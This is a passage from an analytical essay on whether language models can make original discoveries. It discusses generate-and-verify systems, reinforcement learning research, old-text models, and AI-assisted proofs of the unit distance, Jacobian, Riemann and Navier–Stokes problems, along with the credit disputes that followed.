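This refutes the claim that new text is impossible, but it proves little else, because random typing also gives every string some probability. Suppose a new proof is 1,000 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will write the proof about once in $10^{301}$ attempts, which in practice means never. At 0.99 per token, it will write the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. The real odds are somewhat better, because there are many ways to word the same proof. The practical limits are therefore how likely a model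 is to come up with a good new idea and whether anyone can recognise it.

A different problem with Kimuya and colleagues' convex hull condition is that it would put nearly everything a language model does beyond the horizon, including the tasks it does well. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that with more than about 100 dimensions, new data points almost never fall inside the convex hull of a realistically sized training set. Kimuya and colleagues say that language models typically represent a token in 512 to 8,192 dimensions.

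The knowledge cutoff condition makes sense for facts that nobody could work out in advance, such as the result of next year's election. It makes less sense for mathematics, since a theorem proved after the cutoff already followed from axioms in the model's training data.

Kimuya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write programs that would generate measurements from a short circuit protected by diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. The model's numbers fitted Ohm's law to within about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, while the real ones were off by about $6 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms, because real instruments measure voltage and current separately and each measurement adds its own noise. When the researchers supplied the full laboratory procedure, the model's data fell in the wrong voltage range. These results are a good reason not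 to trust invented laboratory data, but one model's failure at one task can't show that the task is impossible. Adding independent noise to each measurement would take only a line or two of code. The law that the real circuit obeys is also a combination of known parts, since Kimuya and colleagues derive it by adding the standard equations for a diode and a resistor.

### Generating many attempts and checking them

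A model that seldom has a good idea can still be useful if something can pick out the good ones. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^N,$$

which is about 63% for 100,000 attempts. But someone still has to find the successful attempt, and that depends on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly passes one bad attempt in 1,000, it will also return about 100 false successes.

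| Attempts | Chance of at least one real success | Average number of real successes | Average number of false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 1,000 |

More attempts make a real success more likely, but only a better verifier or a better model can change the ratio of 100 false successes to each real one. A proof checker almost never passes a wrong proof, so a mathematician who has one can use a model that is nearly always wrong. That model would be impractical for a biologist who has to spend a month in the laboratory testing each candidate.

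A bad verifier may even score an empty answer above a useful one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a common test for simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether the simplified model can predict its own future. The researchers tried a simplification that turns every state of a system into zero. It predicts its own future perfectly, since zero stays zero, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second test, which checked whether the simplified model preserved chosen measurements of the original system, rejected it every time.

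FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how generating and checking can work in practice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It runs in a loop:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions, along with a simple first version of the function that FunSearch will try to improve.
2. FunSearch takes a few high-scoring versions from its database, puts them in a prompt and asks a language model for a better one.
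3. It runs each new version, scores the result and throws away anything that crashes or breaks the rules.
4. It adds the remaining versions to the database and returns to step 2.

The database consists of separate groups of programs. From time to time, FunSearch deletes the programs in the worst groups and restarts those groups with programs from the better ones, so that the search doesn't concentrate on a single approach.

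One of FunSearch's problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three in a line on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote a short function for deciding which points to add first, and checking the resulting set took only simple arithmetic. Runs of this kind used on the order of a million attempts.

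The loop has an advantage over independent attempts because it can build on partial progress. Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and the model has a one in ten chance of finding each one in any attempt. It would find all five at once in only one attempt in 100,000. If the score rises after each improvement and FunSearch keeps the improved version, the model needs about 50 attempts on average. Natural selection gets much of its power in the same way.

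AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a similar loop with stronger language models and can rewrite whole programs. Its developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes.

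Neither the 512-point cap set nor the 48-step method was in anyone's training data, so both results are evidence against the boundary reading, unless the data "cover" every program a model could reach by editing other programs. They are weaker evidence against the recombination reading, because the systems produced each program by changing earlier ones. In Boden's terms, both systems explored a space that people had already defined, using a score that people had chosen.

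The method also depends on the model proposing the right idea at some point. In another experiment from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a model had to suggest a missing term for an equation. The correct term was $\sin 3x$, which the verifier would have scored at 97%, well above the 68% for $\sin 2.9x$. The model proposed $\sin \pi x$, $\sin 2\pi x$ and $\sin 3.7x$, but never $\sin 3x$. Many more attempts might have helped, but a model's outputs tend to resemble one another, so 100,000 attempts may help no more than a much smaller number of independent ones.

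### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

FunSearch leaves its language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to change the model. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, a defender of the boundary reading can say that pretraining still sets the limits.

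Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of quantitative science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

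Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the original solves 2%. With 200 attempts at each, the original has a 98% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one of the two. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly made models better at finding solutions the original models could already reach. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

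One reply is that an original model can get the right answer for the wrong reasons, especially if the answer is a small whole number and the model has hundreds of guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original models even with many attempts.

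Others argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. It generally improved most on the tasks the original model had been worst at.

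*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) is the most direct test of recombination in this dispute. The researchers invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied one function to the output of another. Afterwards the model could also solve problems that chained together more functions than it was trained on, and problems that combined functions it had never seen together. Ordinary training on the same kind of problem didn't have this effect. The model was recombining functions it already knew, but it had gained a general ability to combine them that it lacked before.

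On balance, the replies show that reinforcement learning can add abilities, while Yue and colleagues show that it often doesn't. Both sides mostly used small models and problems with known answers, so their results provide little evidence about original discoveries. The dispute may also matter less in practice than it seems to, because raising the chance of a solution from one in 100,000 to one in ten matters enormously to anyone who wants the solution, even if the original model could have found it eventually.

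### Why a model that discovers things also makes things up

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) suggest that how likely a model is to propose something new and true depends on "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The idea comes from a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she saw only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be of a species she hasn't recorded is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

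Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already applied this method to hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate. A model with well-calibrated probabilities has to assign some probability to statements that weren't in its training data, and the share of monofacts estimates how much. The model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

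Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries must come from the same place, since a discovery is by definition a true statement that wasn't in the data. Kalai and Vempala had assumed that all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, which would make discovery practically impossible. In science, though, some guesses are much better than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore assume a "frontier" of plausible guesses, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For guesses on the frontier, it follows that

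$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If every guess has an even chance of being true, a model will average one hallucination per discovery. If every guess has a 1% chance, it will average 99. A model that sticks to safe guesses makes fewer mistakes, but its discoveries will be smaller.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the theory on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, whose parameters anyone can download. In the first experiment, the models learned from a November 2024 copy of a materials database. They then had to name compounds that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, given the elements, some properties and a partial description of the crystal structure. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all, but kept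 the total number of examples the same. In the second experiment, the models had to propose single changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

In both experiments, the models made more discoveries as the share of monofacts rose. They also made more with 16 attempts than with one. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as the theory predicts. The researchers repeated the test with the number of different element combinations held constant, which ruled out the explanation that datasets with more monofacts were just more varied. When they trained a model on the same examples three or five times, the benefit of monofacts disappeared.

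These results count against the strictest form of the boundary reading, because the models correctly named compounds that entered the database after their knowledge cutoff. But the discoveries were modest, since the prompt supplied the elements and much of the structure, and the researchers already had the answer. They counted only exact matches, so they could have missed good answers that nobody had recorded. The experiments show that models can fill gaps in a well-organised field, which is much less than inventing a new field.

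### Tests with a knowledge cutoff

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, Hassabis would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

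Zahavy (2026), a researcher at the same company, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for abduction, which means coming up with a new hypothesis to explain something. He accepts that they are very good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proving things. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had so little data to find patterns in. Hassabis's test requires abduction, so it could show whether Zahavy is right.

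*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to pretend the year is an earlier one, such as 1911, doesn't reliably keep out later knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* describes it as the largest such model its makers know of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff close to the one Hassabis suggested.

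Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Scanned books contain library stamps and modern catalogue notes, and one model trained on nineteenth-century London texts still wrote "Digitized by Google". Talkie could name the US president of 1936. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner version of GPT-1900, reports that the standard version included some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues removed as much modern material as they could, and taught TypewriterLM to answer questions using responses built almost entirely from words in the old documents.

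The other difficulty is that the models are weak. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens, less than 1/250 of the 15 trillion that Meta used for the model in Morris and colleagues' example. On easy multiple-choice science questions, it got 43% right, compared with 77% for a modern model about half its size. If TypewriterLM failed to come up with general relativity, we would learn very little, since it can't reliably answer school science questions either.

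One developer has tried something easier, using reinforcement learning to train GPT-1900 to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict nineteenth-century physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version. But whoever chose those observations knew they would matter, which physicists in 1900 had to work out.

An October 2026 experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* disguised the history instead of removing it. The researchers gave pairs of competing explanations to an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. One version used the real names of things, another replaced every name, and a third also left out the statistics on how well each explanation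 fitted the data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well overall only when it was given the real names. Without them, it still got relativity right every time, but the researchers think it recognised the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$, which looks the same whatever the symbols are called. They concluded that on these cases the model behaved as if it were remembering the answer rather than judging the explanations.

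The made-up cases complicate that conclusion. The model couldn't have read about them, yet its score on them also fell, from 83% to 25%, when the names were removed. So meaningful names may help a model reason as well as remember. The experiment had only 12 trials per case, the model was small by 2026 standards, and it had to choose between two explanations rather than come up with one. Still, the experiment is a good reason to distrust any claim that a current model has "rediscovered" a famous theory.

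Researchers can also test models on unsolved problems, as the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures were until AI systems helped to refute them in 2026. No solution to such a problem can have leaked into the training data, so researchers can use the strongest current models instead of a weak one trained on old books.

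## What AI's mathematical discoveries show about originality

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers, and Weil deleted his post.

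The episode fits the remix claim well, since an apparent discovery turned out to be a retrieval, though a useful one, because old papers often describe a problem in different words. It also showed that listing a problem as open is poor evidence that an answer to it is new. Seven months later, another OpenAI model solved a much more famous problem from Bloom's list, one that specialists had worked on for decades. Bloom helped write up a checked version of the proof.

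### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In announcing the result, OpenAI (2026) explained that points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if we count a distance longer than the spacing. In a grid with spacing 1, the points $(1, 8)$ and $(4, 7)$ are both $\sqrt{65}$ from the corner $(0, 0)$, because $1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2 = 65$. If we allow for swapped coordinates and minus signs, every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at this distance. Each pair involves two points, so a grid of $n$ points has about $8n$ pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ then turns the distance into 1.

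| Squared distance | Prime factors | Points at that distance from each point | Pairs among $n$ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | about $2n$ |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | about $4n$ |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | about $8n$ |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | about $16n$ |

Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of pairs. But the distance has to fit inside the grid, so $n$ points leave room for only about $\log n / \log\log n$ of these primes. Doubling that many times gives a total of about

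$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. As $n$ grows, $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total grows only slightly faster than $n$.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do much better than this, and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Nobody improved on his grid for almost 80 years. The OpenAI model showed that for infinitely many values of $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a positive number that stays the same as $n$ grows.

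The proof starts from the same grid. Mathematicians can treat the grid point $(a, b)$ as the number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$, and splittings of this kind double the number of pairs in the table. There are many larger number systems of the same type, called number fields. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for $a + bi$. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field, while the model kept the primes fixed and used fields of increasing degree, in which one ordinary prime can split into more factors.

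Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version that works roughly as follows:

1. Take a suitable field of degree $2f$. Each of its numbers corresponds to a point with $f$ coordinates, each of which is a complex number.
2. Use the factors of a split prime to find many numbers whose distance from zero is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Call these numbers "steps".
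3. Collect all the numbers, from a certain lattice in the field, whose coordinates are all smaller than some fixed size. Adding a step to one of these numbers gives another number in the collection, unless the original number was near the edge.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each number. A complex number is a point in a plane, so this leaves a set of points in the plane, with many pairs exactly one unit apart.

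The collection has at most $A^f$ points, and at least $B^f$ pairs if we count each pair twice, where $A$ and $B$ don't depend on $f$. The number of pairs is therefore at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{\log B / \log A}.$$

If $B$ is larger than $A$, the exponent is above 1, and it stays the same however large $f$ gets.

The difficulty is keeping $B$ larger than $A$. In most sequences of fields, the lattice gets sparser as the degree rises, which reduces the number of pairs. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that this sparseness stays within a fixed limit in some infinite sequences of fields, known as class field towers. The model used a tower of this kind in which enough primes also split.

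The gain is tiny. The original proof gave no value for $\delta$, and the simplified one gives about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, a mathematician who co-wrote the companion paper, later raised it to 0.014. Even with that value, $n^{1.014}$ doesn't reach twice $n$ until there are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ points. But Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed gain, however small.

### How original the proof was

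OpenAI says a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics, produced the proof while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems. Nine mathematicians who were not among the OpenAI staff who ran the model added personal comments to the companion paper. They disagree about how much credit for originality the proof deserves.

Arul Shankar gave AI the most credit, writing that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He had read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. It tried many ideas from different parts of mathematics and dropped them quickly, until it reached the crucial one and worked through it methodically.

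The result surprised Bloom, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample, and even less when he saw what kind of counterexample it was. He called the construction a "natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of Erdős's grid. He also learned less about geometry from it than he would have expected to learn from a proof of the conjecture, which would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools.

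Much evidence supports Bloom's description. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier work by three groups of mathematicians, including Golod and Shafarevich. Others had used class field towers since the 1980s to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent understanding the model's proof.

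Sawin explained why the step was still hard to see. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to replace $a + bi$ with some other fixed field, but he found that every such field gives the same bound as Erdős's. Someone who tried a few fields would reasonably conclude that the choice didn't matter and give up, because the advantage appears only when the degree of the field keeps growing.

Jacob Tsimerman had made almost the same mistake. He briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree but didn't find one. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it involves so many choices and often doesn't work out. He agreed that nothing in the finished proof is all that surprising, but warned that it is tempting to look at any completed proof and "declare it obvious after the fact".

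Tsimerman's experience is better evidence than Wood's estimate, because he actually tried and her team of experts is hypothetical. But Wood also pointed out that nobody had any reason to assemble such a team. Bloom listed what a person would have needed: time for the problem, willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, confidence in other number fields, and enough knowledge of class field theory to solve it. Few people meet all four conditions. On this view, the model mostly contributed patience, breadth, and a willingness to try something unpromising.

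Wood also pointed out that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. If a person had left out those references, mathematicians would assume the person hadn't read them and had come up with the ideas independently. We can't assume this about a model, which is in some sense familiar with everything in its training data. Victor Wang believed the chain of thought suggested that the model had used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna on towers of number fields.

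If the "parts" are ideas and methods, the proof doesn't refute the recombination reading, because specialists found nearly every part in the existing literature. But it does undermine the inference people draw from that reading, because even if the proof was recombination, it settled a question that, according to Noga Alon, many excellent researchers had tried and failed to answer.

One success is also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Wood noted that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt observed that the best mathematics AI had produced on its own came from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some portion. Human mathematicians, by contrast, pick a few questions and spend years on them.

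### Measuring difficulty by the length of the hints

Fields medalist Tim Gowers suggested a way to make this argument depend less on taste. He and his colleagues at Cambridge measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This ranges from no hints for a routine proof to many for one that depends on several strange ideas.

They count the length of the hints in bits, or yes-or-no choices. An expert could do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possible hints, so Gowers suggests a measure such as

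$$2^k + t,$$

where $t$ is the time that the expert needs to finish the proof with the hint in hand. Ten bits of hints allow 1,024 possibilities, which a patient person might work through. Forty bits allow about a trillion.

For the unit distance proof, Gowers proposed these hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Let the degree of the fields keep growing, but use only prime ideals whose size stays below a fixed limit. (Prime ideals play the part of prime numbers in these fields.)

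A hint gives an expert more information the less the expert expected it. The hint to look for a counterexample would give one bit to someone who thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, but $\log_2 50$, or nearly six bits, to someone who gave it a 2% chance of being false. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The hint about generalising would give very little information because it is so common in mathematics. The last hint came from Sawin, who thought it would have helped him a lot but probably wouldn't have reduced the rest to an exercise.

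Gowers's impression was that the total is fairly short. He compared it with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a closely related Erdős problem, about how many different distances a set of points must have. That proof introduced several surprising ideas to the subject, and he suspected that its hints would be quite a bit longer. He said he was "speculating wildly", and nobody has calculated the length for either proof. Tsimerman's warning also applies to this method, because the people who write the hints have already read the proof.

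Still, the idea helps judge the boundary reading, because it replaces a vague region "covered by the data" with the testable claim that AI can find proofs that need short hints but not proofs that need long ones. In May 2026, Gowers thought this might be true of AI at the time. He had been relieved to hear that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample without deep insight, whereas a proof would have seemed to need a major new idea. But he didn't expect the limit to last. He saw no sign that the model searched through possible hints less efficiently than people do, and he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that couldn't easily be dismissed as easier than they had looked.

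### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Fable and explains why the example works.

The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so no two starting points land in the same place. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope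 is a straight line.

The counterexample uses three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$. If we write $u$ for $1+xy$ and $v$ for $4+3xy$, the map is

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + uvy^2,\\
F_2 &= y + 3xu^2 z + 3xvy^2,\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}
$$

Its Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere. Yet the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all land on $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check this by hand. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, for example, $u$ and $v$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, so

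$$F_1 = -\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} + \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac14 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,$$

and $F_2$ and $F_3$ both come to zero.

An example that is so easy to check sounds like an ideal target for generating many attempts and checking them, but Tao thought that brute force was very unlikely to find it. The polynomials have degree seven, so their Jacobian determinant could have terms of any degree up to 18. For the determinant to be constant, every coefficient except the constant one has to cancel. That makes

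$$\binom{21}{3} - 1 = 1{,}329$$

equations. (Tao's post gives the same formula but misprints the answer as 1,299.) He compared this with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables. The map has three such polynomials, so a search could adjust 360 numbers, which is still far fewer than the number of equations. Someone choosing coefficients at random would essentially never satisfy all of them.

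The equations have a solution because the map has a hidden structure. It multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial we started with, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. But if we know roughly which linear factor we started with, we can recover it exactly, as long as the quadratic doesn't share its root. Multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

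The remaining task is to cut this example down to three dimensions so that the set of starting pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One particular slice works. Tao calls this a miracle. He can verify it by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Once again the parts are old, since mathematicians have multiplied polynomials for centuries. In Gowers's terms, "study the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic" might be a short hint, though a very surprising one. But Tao's explanation is a reconstruction, and the model may have reached the formula by a different route. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with suggesting the problem. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew says that one can check that the result is correct, "but it would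 be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao's post supplied much of that story within two days. The speed suggests the example was close to ideas mathematicians already understood, although none had found it in 87 years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same July article, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding filler. Four months later, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took more than 250,000 pages when written out. Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

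Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a very tight limit on how far the estimate can be from the true count.

Alpöge and Claude worked together on this proof for months. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two quite different ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. That method depends on counting the same root several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude decided to imitate it by chaining together many copies of a construction called a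 theta lift. Claude proposed using $\sqrt{X}$ copies for a sum of length $X$, or a million copies for a sum of a trillion terms. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says Claude left him in awe dozens of times.

His account is the best available evidence about who contributed what, but it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The Lean code proves the theorem but doesn't record who thought of each step. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That sounds like recombination on a very large scale, but specialists can't list the parts or say whether any are new until someone writes a version that people can read.

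Claude had produced a smaller result about the same problem earlier in the year, with less expert guidance. Someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed, but the attempt produced a new partial result, according to Anthropic. This is a rare case of a model proving a theorem that nobody had asked for. Claude wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague then worked out how it related to earlier research.

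### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

In the cases above, people disagree about how far a model moved beyond published work. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations is instead about whether a model benefited from unpublished work.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

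Most experts leave that force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a fluid blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might be the key to making the equations break down, as Scientific American explains. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach about a year before the announcement, working with Alpöge and several language models. Buckmaster and Alpöge saw this as a private collaboration, separate from Alpöge's job at Anthropic.

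| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two million-dollar problems have been solved, and sets the model to work on the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
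| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result, and Buckmaster makes his concerns public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used the same method to solve the full problem. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster also raised the possibility that private material had contributed to the solution. The pair had been using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, so their drafts had passed through the company's systems. Buckmaster said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

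OpenAI agrees that rumours about the pair prompted its effort, but says it realised only later whom they were about. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products, stripped of identifying details, helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

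The two sides also describe the proofs differently. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that its Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force. In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett agrees that OpenAI used a different method for its Euler result, but reports that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

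A similar method is weak evidence of a leak, because the model had other ways to find it. The official statement of the problem has four versions, two of which include an outside force. OpenAI says it gave different versions to different groups of agents, so some groups would have worked on the forced equations even without a leak. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Buckmaster reasonably replies that hardly anybody else was trying this route, and that he didn't think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone.

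Better evidence could come from OpenAI's records. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, which should show when the main ideas first appeared and whether they followed from a published paper, a prompt or the agents' own Euler proof. An investigator would also need the prompts in which OpenAI's staff combined the most useful findings from different groups. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of those prompts. Other company records should show whether the pair's Codex sessions were eligible for training. Mills notes that by default OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

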